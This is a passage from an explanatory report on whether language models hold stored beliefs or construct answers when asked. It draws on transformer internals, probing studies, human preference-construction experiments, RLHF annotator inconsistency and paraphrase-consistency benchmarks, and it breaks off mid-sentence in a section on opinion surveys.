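# Stored beliefs and answers constructed at query time in language models

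## How a language model produces an answer, and what could be stored beforehand

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for forecasts, opinions and preferences as well as facts. Suppose someone asks an assistant how likely a major earthquake is to hit Istanbul before 2040, and it replies "about 40%". The model may have already stored an estimate of the risk and retrieved it in response to the question. Or it may have stored only relevant information, such as the geology of the fault and the dates of earlier earthquakes, and computed 40% from that information when asked.

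The difference matters to anyone using the reply as evidence of what the model believes. If the model had already stored an estimate, asking is a way of measuring it, and clumsy wording adds error to the measurement. If the model constructed the number while replying, the wording may have helped produce it, and there may be no earlier estimate that a better question could recover.

### From tokens to an answer

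A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write one step of this process as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions in the text. The term m comes from a small network that works on each position separately. The vectors that the model computes are called activations, and it computes new ones for every text. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model computes a and m. Training sets the weights, and they are the same in every conversation.

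After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually by sampling at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of "40%" is therefore one sample from a distribution, and the same question may get "35%" the next time. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context, the text the model uses to predict the next token, so the model can use intermediate results written there when it produces later tokens.

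In each layer, a mask stops attention from carrying information from later positions to earlier ones, so the vector for the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens.

This also means that the vectors for old tokens do not change as the text grows, so serving software keeps part of the earlier computation in a cache (the "key-value" or KV cache). Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, observe that the cached values at each position are a deterministic function of the weights and the tokens up to that position. The only randomness comes from sampling the tokens. They conclude that when an assistant in a guessing game claims to have chosen a secret number but never wrote it down as tokens, the cache does not contain that choice.

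Engineers who try to reuse caches run into problems because cached values depend on both the model's weights and the preceding text. *KVShareArena* (2026) reports that two models with the same architecture but different weights produce different cached values for the same text, and that a cache becomes inaccurate when the text before it changes. *AgentKVShift* (2026) describes the second problem in software agents that encode a memory once and retrieve it later under another query, when the model would compute different activations for the same tokens.

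### The same passage before and after its question

Activations at tokens that come before a question therefore cannot depend on the question, and many later tests rely on this. For example, suppose a model reads this passage: "The river at Alder Mill flooded in 1990, 2003, 2007, 2014 and 2020. In 2021 the council raised the embankment by a metre." It is then asked how likely another flood is within ten years.

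If the passage comes before the question, the model has no access to the question when it processes "metre", so its activations there would be the same if the next sentence asked who paid for the work. If those activations contain an estimate of the flood risk, the model computed it before it saw the question. This could happen because training rewards whatever helps to predict later text, and passages about floods often lead to discussion of risk. Otherwise, the model has to compute the estimate at the question's tokens or after them, by attending back to the dates and the embankment.

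If the question comes before the passage, the model can use the question while processing every token of the passage, and it may revise a running estimate at each date. Finding an estimate at "2020" in this arrangement therefore doesn't show whether the model had one before it read the question.

Two experiments show that the order of a prompt's parts affects how models answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared multiple-choice prompts that put the context first with prompts that put the question and answer options first. Performance was worse with the question and options first, where the model computes its vectors for the options without any information from the context. Repeating the options after the context narrowed the gap, as did letting the model write out its reasoning. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested a model that takes images as well as text. When the question came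 last, cutting the direct attention link from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, cutting that link had no measurable effect, but cutting the link to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

In practice, "before the question" has to mean before anything that reveals what the question will be, such as an instruction at the top of the conversation to assess flood risks or an earlier question on the same subject. The clearest case, which is common, is a document that a system processes before anyone has decided what to ask about it. *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) deals with caches that software builds once from a document and then uses to answer many questions that weren't known in advance.

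### Stored, assembled and wording-dependent answers

A *stored answer* is an estimate or verdict on a particular question that exists before anyone asks it, and that the model reads out when asked. It may be in the weights, where it predates the whole conversation, or in activations that the model computed while processing a passage. When a model is asked who owns Beats Music and replies "Apple", it is probably giving a stored answer.

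Even this takes some computation. Geva and colleagues traced such completions in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using only cases that the models got right. As the early layers process the last token of a subject's name, they add many associated attributes to its vector. At the last token of "Iron Man", for instance, the vector pointed to words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final position, and attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute. So a stored answer can lie in the weights without appearing in any activation until the text mentions its subject, and it can then appear before the question is complete.

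An *assembled answer* is one that the model computes from stored material after it receives the question, and that is the same for equivalent phrasings of the question. For example, a model that has stored the years of Mozart's birth (1756), his death (1791) and the fall of the Bastille (1789) can work out that Mozart was alive when the Bastille fell, even if it hasn't stored that answer. It should give the same answer if someone asks whether the Bastille fell within Mozart's lifetime.

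A *wording-dependent answer* changes between equivalent forms of a question in a way that no single estimate can explain. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, in a fresh conversation, a 45% chance that it will not. The second answer implies a 55% chance of passing, so the two replies cannot both report the same estimate. Two replies could also differ because of sampling alone, so testing for wording dependence requires repeated samples for each wording.

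| Kind of answer | Equivalent rewordings | Activations before the question | Edits to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Same answer, apart from errors in reporting it | May already contain the answer | Changing the record changes the answer under every wording, even if the facts behind it stay put |
| Assembled | Same answer | Contain the ingredients at most | Changing an ingredient changes the answer, with no training on the question itself |
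| Wording-dependent | Different answers | Contain no one estimate that accounts for all the replies | A change trained on one wording may not carry over to another |

Rewording a question cannot by itself show whether a model stored the answer or assembled it, because either kind of answer should stay the same. Changing a fact that the answer depends on is a better test. If someone retrained the model to put Mozart's death in 1785, an assembled answer to whether he was alive when the Bastille was stormed in 1789 should change from yes to no, while a separately stored answer could stay yes and contradict the new date.

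Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, set out the comparisons that such a test needs. In their example, they edit a model's response to the claim that a viper is a vertebrate, then check a paraphrase ("Vipers are vertebrates"), a claim that follows from it (a viper has a brain) and a similar but logically independent claim (a viper is venomous). The edit should change the model's responses to the first two but not the third. Their models were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time, but with about 100 million weights they are tiny by current standards, and the test design is now more useful than the results.

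If a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, that is evidence against a single stored estimate, but the model could still have stored several. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "fragmented" theories of human belief, on which a person may store several copies of a belief in separate networks and update one without the others. Similarly, two wordings of a question could lead a model to two stored records that disagree.

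*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) draws a related distinction. It calls a model's beliefs explicit if they appear directly in its training text and implicit if the model reconstructs them by combining pieces of information. This classifies beliefs by origin, which doesn't determine whether the model stored an answer before the query. For example, a model may have to reconstruct a claim that appeared in its training text, and it may have a stored answer to a question that no training document addressed.

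### Why "constructed" does not mean "not believed"

A model may have had a belief on a matter beforehand even if it constructed its answer on the spot. Philosophers have long accepted this possibility for people. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett remarks that it is no news to his readers that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although the thought had probably never occurred to them. They had believed it for years, but they are unlikely to have formed and confirmed the hypothesis as children, or to have already derived it from other beliefs.

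The usual response is to distinguish explicit from tacit (or implicit) belief. A person believes something explicitly if a representation with that content is in their mind in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out one common proposal, that a person believes something tacitly if they can swiftly derive it from their explicit beliefs. On this view, someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without storing each of these separately. This distinction is separate from whether a belief is in use at the moment, since a man who finds plaid ties hideous still believes it when he is thinking about something else.

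However, being able to derive a claim cannot be enough for believing it, or people would believe every consequence they could work out. Robert Audi (1994) distinguished believing something from being disposed to believe it. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates the difference with the claim that 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up the digits can work this out in a moment (1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is not divisible by 3), but most people do not seem to believe it until they have done the sum.

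By Audi's distinction, an assembled answer can therefore be either a tacit belief or something the model was only disposed to arrive at. The Mozart verdict looks like the first, and a forecast reached after pages of written reasoning looks more like the second. Swiftness comes in degrees, so there will be cases in between. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for a latent belief in the form of one number that predicts many of a model's replies. Evidence for such a number does not show that it was stored, because a reliably assembled answer could also supply it.

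Schwitzgebel thinks the division between stored and tacit beliefs is a pseudo-distinction that nobody could realistically test in people. Response times are a poor test because too many other things affect how fast a person answers a question about, say, the beer in the fridge. The objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can record every activation, rerun an identical text and alter the weights, but it still has some force. Dennett describes a designer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program encoded that rule and the tendency emerged from everything else the program did. A trained network could likewise have a steady opinion that is neither a record nor a quick inference from records, and the standards for calling that a belief are in dispute.

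### Probes and activation patching

Researchers looking for an estimate in a model's activations usually start by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from the activations at a chosen layer. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and converts it into a probability. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the activations contain information about the property.

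A model's activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer picked out the correct answer in 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

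*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for true and false statements more directly, by splitting the activations of Google's model Gemma-2-9B into many separate features and deleting some of them. Deleting features that mattered for both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

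Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on two texts, say the Alder Mill passage with its five floods and a version of equal length that reports none. They then run the second text again, replacing the activation at one token and layer with the corresponding activation from the first. If the forecast rises, that activation carries something that affects the answer. A related method, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct completion fell by up to 60%.

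Probing and patching can give conflicting results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the image regions that showed the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little of the count from those regions. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the same regions, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

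It is also hard to tell a stored answer from the ingredients of an assembled one. A probe that predicts the flood forecast from activations at "metre" may have detected an estimate stored there. Alternatively, it may have detected the number of past floods and the height of the embankment, and learned during its own training to combine them into an estimate. Patching alone cannot distinguish these cases, because replacing the activations that carry the flood dates would change the forecast whether or not an estimate was stored with them.

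## Experiments on people: preferences formed while answering

Psychologists and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether people look up their preferences or work them out when asked. Researchers cannot return a person to an earlier mental state and ask a different question, so in many experiments they ask for the same preference in two ways and compare the answers.

The comparison relies on procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. Weighing meets this requirement because, of two stones, the one that sinks on a pan balance also gives the higher reading on a kitchen scale. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) likens choosing between two options to using the balance, and pricing each option separately to using the scale. If a person has a stored value for each option, both procedures use those values and should rank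 the options the same way.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets on which they expected the two procedures to disagree. One pair was:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

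The bets have almost the same expected value, $3.95 for the safer one (0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1) and $3.94 for the long shot (0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2). In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. No money was at stake in either task.

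The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) then put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed as in the others, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

Careless answers would also produce some reversals. To test this explanation, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that random errors sometimes flip the choice and sometimes flip the order of the prices. Let a be the share of cases where the safer bet wins both times and d the share where the long shot does. Let b be the share where the student chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Whatever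 the two error rates are, the model implies

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The observed shares were a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The closest value, p = 0.5, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

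Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

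In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money. After a man named his selling price for a bet, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise, the man played it. His price determined whether he sold the bet but not how much he was paid for it, so he could not gain by exaggerating. Six of the men still reversed at every opportunity, and five more did so sometimes.

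The experimenter then tried to get these eleven to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after hearing how someone could use their answers to keep taking points from them. That person would sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safer bet, which they liked better, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again. The remaining two kept their answers and insisted that these reflected how they felt. One man said he did not arrive at a price the way he arrived at a choice, and called the two "different models".

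### Attempts to remove the effect

The result was unwelcome to economists because economic theory generally assumes that people rank their options and choose the highest. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) openly designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including weak incentives, the lack of an option to declare indifference, and the chance that people behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They adjusted the design to address these objections, and the reversals persisted.

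Later economists raised the stakes and laid the cash on the desk in front of the participants, but got much the same result. According to Slovic, two teams eventually eliminated the effect in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that one of those teams, Cox and Grether, reduced it.

A reversal could mean that pricing and choosing draw on different values, or that the person's preferences are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these explanations by adding a sum of cash that lay between the person's two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $4. They then choose between the long shot and $5. If they take the $5, they have overpriced the long shot by their own standard. If they take the long shot but prefer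 $5 to the safer bet, their preferences are circular. Circular preferences accounted for 10% of the reversals, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. In related work, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences while answering rather than read them off a "master list". He limited this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. His word "constructed" covers both what this report calls assembled answers and what it calls wording-dependent answers, but the preference reversals are evidence only of wording dependence.

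### Consistent answers around an arbitrary starting point

Reversals expose construction through inconsistency. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that people can also construct answers that look perfectly orderly.

Fifty-five business students said whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

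A student might have taken some hint about quality from the first price, even a random one. The next experiments therefore used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price and which everyone heard before naming an amount. In one experiment with 132 people, one group was first asked whether they would listen to the sound again for 10 cents, another was asked the same about 50 cents, and a third was not asked. Everyone then gave the smallest payment they would accept to hear sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. This gap did not close over nine rounds, although people in every group asked for more money to hear longer sounds.

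Another experiment, with 90 students, used sounds ten times as long and varied their order.

| Order of the sounds | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 300, then 600 seconds | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| 600, 300, then 100 seconds | $5.16 | $3.65 | $2.01 |

Within each row, people charged more for longer sounds, as anyone with a settled dislike of the noise would. But the price for the same 300-second sound was $5.56 in one order and $3.65 in the other. The students seem to have had little idea what to charge for the first sound, and to have adjusted up or down from that first price.

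Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they agree to $25 for the ordinary bottle, they will have to value the rare one at more than $25. The first answer becomes a precedent, and later answers are made consistent with it. To test this account, 44 students heard three different sounds with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in either rising or falling order. Those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents for the third sound, and those who started at 90 cents asked for 63, even though the first group's last anchor was 90 cents and the second group's was 10. If people had treated the anchors as information, the order should not have mattered by the end.

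Consistency is therefore weak evidence of a prior preference when the answers come from one sitting. A researcher who saw only the top row of the table could fit a smooth curve relating price to duration and conclude that the students had known their price per minute all along. The arbitrariness shows up only when people with different starting points are compared. The same problem arises when a chatbot answers twenty related questions in one conversation, because it can make later replies agree with the earlier ones in its context. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes that source of agreement.

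However, when the students ranked the 300-second sound against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the anchor had no detectable effect on where they put it. They may have had a fairly stable sense of how unpleasant the sound was but no stored rate for converting that into dollars. In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers found that some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

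### Survey answers and what comes to mind

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that survey respondents' answers to the same political questions in repeated interviews were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call these replies non-attitudes.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained the instability differently. They argued that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and lack opinions as specific as the questions, so they answer from whatever ideas are most on their minds at that moment.

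To see how unstable such answers could be, suppose a woman has six considerations in favour of a new tax and four against. When an interviewer calls, three of them come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. She will support the tax two-thirds of the time, and two separate interviews will get the same answer only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9). Her answer can differ between interviews without her having changed her mind. Her stored considerations still determine how often she says yes, although she may never have stored a verdict.

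If this is right, a question that brings particular considerations to mind should change people's answers. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, tested this by adding different frames to survey questions. The frames changed the pattern of support in two of the four issue areas. Zaller later acknowledged that the broader model he developed in the 1990s overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. For example, a person with ten considerations all on one side would give the same answer whichever three came to mind.

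In query theory, preferences depend on the order in which considerations come to mind. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed the theory in 2007 to explain why people who own a mug ask for much more money to sell it than others would give up to get one. In their account, people ask themselves a series of questions, such as "why keep the mug?" and "why prefer the money?", and recalling answers to the first makes it harder to recall answers to the next. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug, while non-owners start with reasons to take the money. When the researchers had people list their reasons in a set order, changing that order could eliminate the price gap.

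This mechanism could lead two people with the same stored material to different values. Something similar could happen in a model that writes out its reasoning, though query theory's explanation depends on interference in human memory, and a model can still attend to every earlier token.

### Judgments made on arrival and judgments made from memory

In 1986, Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished between on-line and memory-based judgments, the closest human counterpart to probing a model before and after a question. A person makes an *on-line* judgment as information arrives and updates it with each new item. They make a *memory-based* judgment only when asked, by recalling what they can of the information and evaluating that.

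Someone who reads the Alder Mill passage expecting to estimate the flood risk can judge it on-line, while reading. A reader who expects a question about the town council has no reason to do this, and if the question is about flooding instead, they have to estimate the risk from whatever dates they remember.

Hastie and Park could not observe a running estimate directly, so they looked at the correlation between what people recalled and what they concluded. If people judge from memory, those who recall more floods should give higher estimates. If they judge on-line, they can report their estimate after forgetting much of the evidence, so the correlation should be weak. The experiments fitted this pattern, with stronger correlations when the request for a judgment came as a surprise. Hastie and Park recognised a weakness in the test, which is that people who have already reached a judgment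 may find it easier to recall evidence that supports it, and this would also produce a correlation.

Any earlier hint of the question spoils the test, as it does with a model. Asking people at the start to "form an impression" gives them a reason to judge on-line, as the information arrives. Even without such a hint, people form some judgments spontaneously, such as whether they like someone, so they may already have a judgment before the experimenter asks for it.

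With a language model, researchers can look for the running estimate in the activations instead of inferring it from what the model recalls. But the correlation test transfers poorly. A person who judges from memory has lost some of the evidence, and the judgment reflects those gaps. A model that answers after reading a short passage still has the vectors for every date available, so it can construct its answer from the full evidence without showing such gaps.

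### How long a constructed preference lasts

People who construct a preference while making a decision might keep it and have a stored answer the next time. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested this with an imaginary choice between two job offers. Students first rated job features, such as working in a cubicle, from −5 to +5. They then chose between the offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but a salary $600 below the industry average of $40,000 and little holiday. The other had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle, but paid $800 above the average and offered more holiday. The students rated the features again right after choosing, and once more after a delay.

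By the time the students chose a job, their ratings of the jobs' features had shifted in favour of the one they chose. Those who picked the better-paid job, for example, rated its advantages higher than before and the other job's advantages lower. These shifts strengthened preferences the students already had, and there was no sign that they reversed any. In the first experiment, with 28 students, the ratings had returned to near their starting level a week later.

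A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, repeated the ratings within about 15 minutes. In three of the four groups of choosers, the ratings no longer differed significantly from their starting values. Ratings from the group that chose the better-paid job in the first pair still clearly favoured that job. The groups were small, so some change may have lasted in the other three as well. The rating questions asked at the decision named the company ("At Bonnie's Best, you will..."), so a student could have rated its cubicle less harshly because of the salary that came with it. Simon and colleagues reply that this would not easily explain why the ratings of all the features moved in the predicted direction.

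Their explanation uses a simple neural network in which the features and the options support or inhibit one another until the network settles. On this view, a preference constructed during a decision consists of temporary activations and doesn't change the longer-lasting connection weights. The division is sharper in language models, since no conversation changes their weights. But the students' shifts faded within 15 minutes, whereas a model that has just argued for one job keeps that argument in its context until the conversation ends or the software removes the text.

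The students choosing jobs returned to baseline quickly, while the first price in the anchoring experiments influenced people for the whole session. A likely reason is that the people pricing sounds kept pricing similar sounds and had earlier prices to stay consistent with. The students learned that both job offers had disappeared and did something else for ten minutes, so they had less reason to defend their choice.

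### Discovered, inherent and learned preferences

Charles Plott, an economist who had worked with Grether to try to remove preference reversals, proposed in 1996 that people *discover* their preferences. In his view, a person has coherent preferences but does not know them well at first, so early answers are partly impulsive. With practice, feedback and real incentives, the answers move towards those preferences. This view predicts the disappearance of reversals seen in some markets.

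People's answers can also converge without reflecting a preference they already had. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight people bid against each other to listen to the unpleasant sound. The three lowest bidders heard it, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds the bids within each group moved closer together, but the price they converged on depended on the arbitrary anchor the group had started from. For the 60-second sound, bids averaged $2.11 in the groups that started from an anchor of $1 and 67 cents in the groups that started from 10 cents.

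Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had concentrated on how preferences are constructed and neglected *inherent* preferences. These are lasting dispositions to like or dislike something, and they may stay dormant until the person encounters it. For example, someone may be disposed to love a food they have never tasted, and the first mouthful reveals this disposition rather than creating it. Experiments on construction tend to use closely matched options, such as two bets with the same expected value, where small influences can change the answer. These experiments are weaker evidence of how often such influences matter when one option suits the person far better.

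Audi's distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it has a parallel for preferences. If being disposed to prefer something counts as preferring it, someone can construct their answer when asked and still report a preference they had all along.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue for a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, in which people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. They give the example of someone buying a first baby stroller, who may not know whether they prefer a heavy one for stability or a light one for ease of handling, while a parent who has pushed a heavy one for years knows which they prefer.

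In their first study, 84 students encountered unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Some only read descriptions, some also heard the sounds, and some chose between pairs. Half of the last group had easy choices, in which one sound was plainly better, and half had to trade one feature against another. Everyone then made 45 further comparisons. Preferences stabilized fastest in the people who had faced trade-offs. In two more studies, making a choice, and repeating it, also increased stability.

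Plott's account and the precedent account can both explain this, because the students might have been finding out what they disliked or learning to follow a rule they had made up in the first few trials. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter would have to push different people towards different starting points and see whether their answers converge with practice. The auctions did this for prices, and the prices did not converge.

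### Human ratings used to train language models

These distinctions have a practical use in AI because developers train chat assistants partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rate or compare replies, a separate model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the assistant to score well with that model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether the ratings record preferences at all. They separate three ways in which a rating can fail from the case where an annotator has a genuine preference:

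- With a *non-attitude*, the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires an answer.
- With a *constructed preference*, the annotator builds a judgment from whatever is salient, so it may change with the context.
- With a *measurement artifact*, the rating comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing task or an annotator who did not read the reply.

In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, researchers found 44 cases where one person rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or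 evasive.

These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also classify an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from this rule.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request that used different technical language.

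Averaging over many annotators would remove such differences if they were random noise, but the less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Leaving them out reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. A ceiling effect could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would train a better model.

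They also accept that a variable preference can be worth learning from. If someone favours one reply over another in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference, provided that the variation reflects considerations the person cares about and not the order of the replies. Some problems don't show up as inconsistency. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will repeat their own ratings a month later, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values unless someone asks them what they thought the word meant.

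## Behavioural tests: the same question in different words

A researcher can ask a language model the same question in ten wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and see whether the answers match. Unless software supplies it, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so its earlier answers don't affect later ones. The test is more awkward with people because they remember what they have just answered.

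### How a paraphrase test works

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, an early large test of this kind, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as which network first showed a television series. Its patterns for the television relation include "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y". The researchers replace X with a name such as *Homeland*, and the model fills in Y from a list of answers that occur for the relation.

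The score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model completes five wordings of a sentence about *Homeland*, four with "Showtime" and one with "HBO". Six of the ten pairs match, so the score is 60%, even though the model gave the same answer for four of the five wordings. A split of three to two would give 40% (3 + 1 matching pairs).

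BERT-large was the most consistent model in the study, at 61.1%. It got 48.1% of facts right with a standard wording but only 29.5% with every wording. A simple rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whichever name the question asks about, was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

Newer tests let models answer freely, but many compare only whether each answer is correct, so two different wrong dates count as agreement.

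### Facts

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They had GPT-4.1 mini reword each question, then removed near-copies and any rewording that failed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Human judges agreed with these checks on 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The models answered with sampling turned off.

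GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of a set of obscure factual questions right in their original wording, and 38.4% right by majority vote across wordings. The two scores were almost the same because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. For 29.7% of the questions, its replies across wordings were a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The highest rate of mixed results was 47.6%, from a very small model on school mathematics.

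A larger study by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), counted the questions that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. For the median model, these made up 55% of questions about common misconceptions, 37% of general knowledge questions, and 20–24% of questions on mathematics or the use of software tools. The figure was only 6% for the obscure facts, because most models got most of those wrong however the question was phrased.

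Larger models tend to be more consistent. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) found this by comparing direct questions with equivalent questions broken into steps, though the leading models it tested still sometimes contradicted themselves. Most of the models in the two studies by Faghih and colleagues are small or more than a year old, so their figures probably overstate the inconsistency of today's strongest models. The effect of written reasoning is less clear. In the first study, it made the Qwen 3 models more consistent on average. In the second, it lowered the share of general knowledge questions they got right under every wording by 10.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only 3.0.

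Some models would have scored up to 30 points higher if a correct answer under any one wording had counted. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but do not always retrieve it. That is plausible for an obscure date, which a model is unlikely to guess. A higher score is much weaker evidence of knowledge on multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options each time would get at least one of ten wordings right 94% of the time.

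Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on what else the request asks for. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small models for 3,000 facts, first one at a time and then in groups of five. For 73–78% of facts, the two answers were either both right or both wrong, but in many of these cases both were wrong. If a model got 40% right in one format and 35% in the other, with no connection between them, its answers would still match in this way 53% of the time. Within the groups, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. A model can therefore have a fact stored and fail to produce it when the same request asks for several others.

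### Opinions and values

Opinions have no correct answer to score against, so researchers compare the size of the variation with something else. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models and computed

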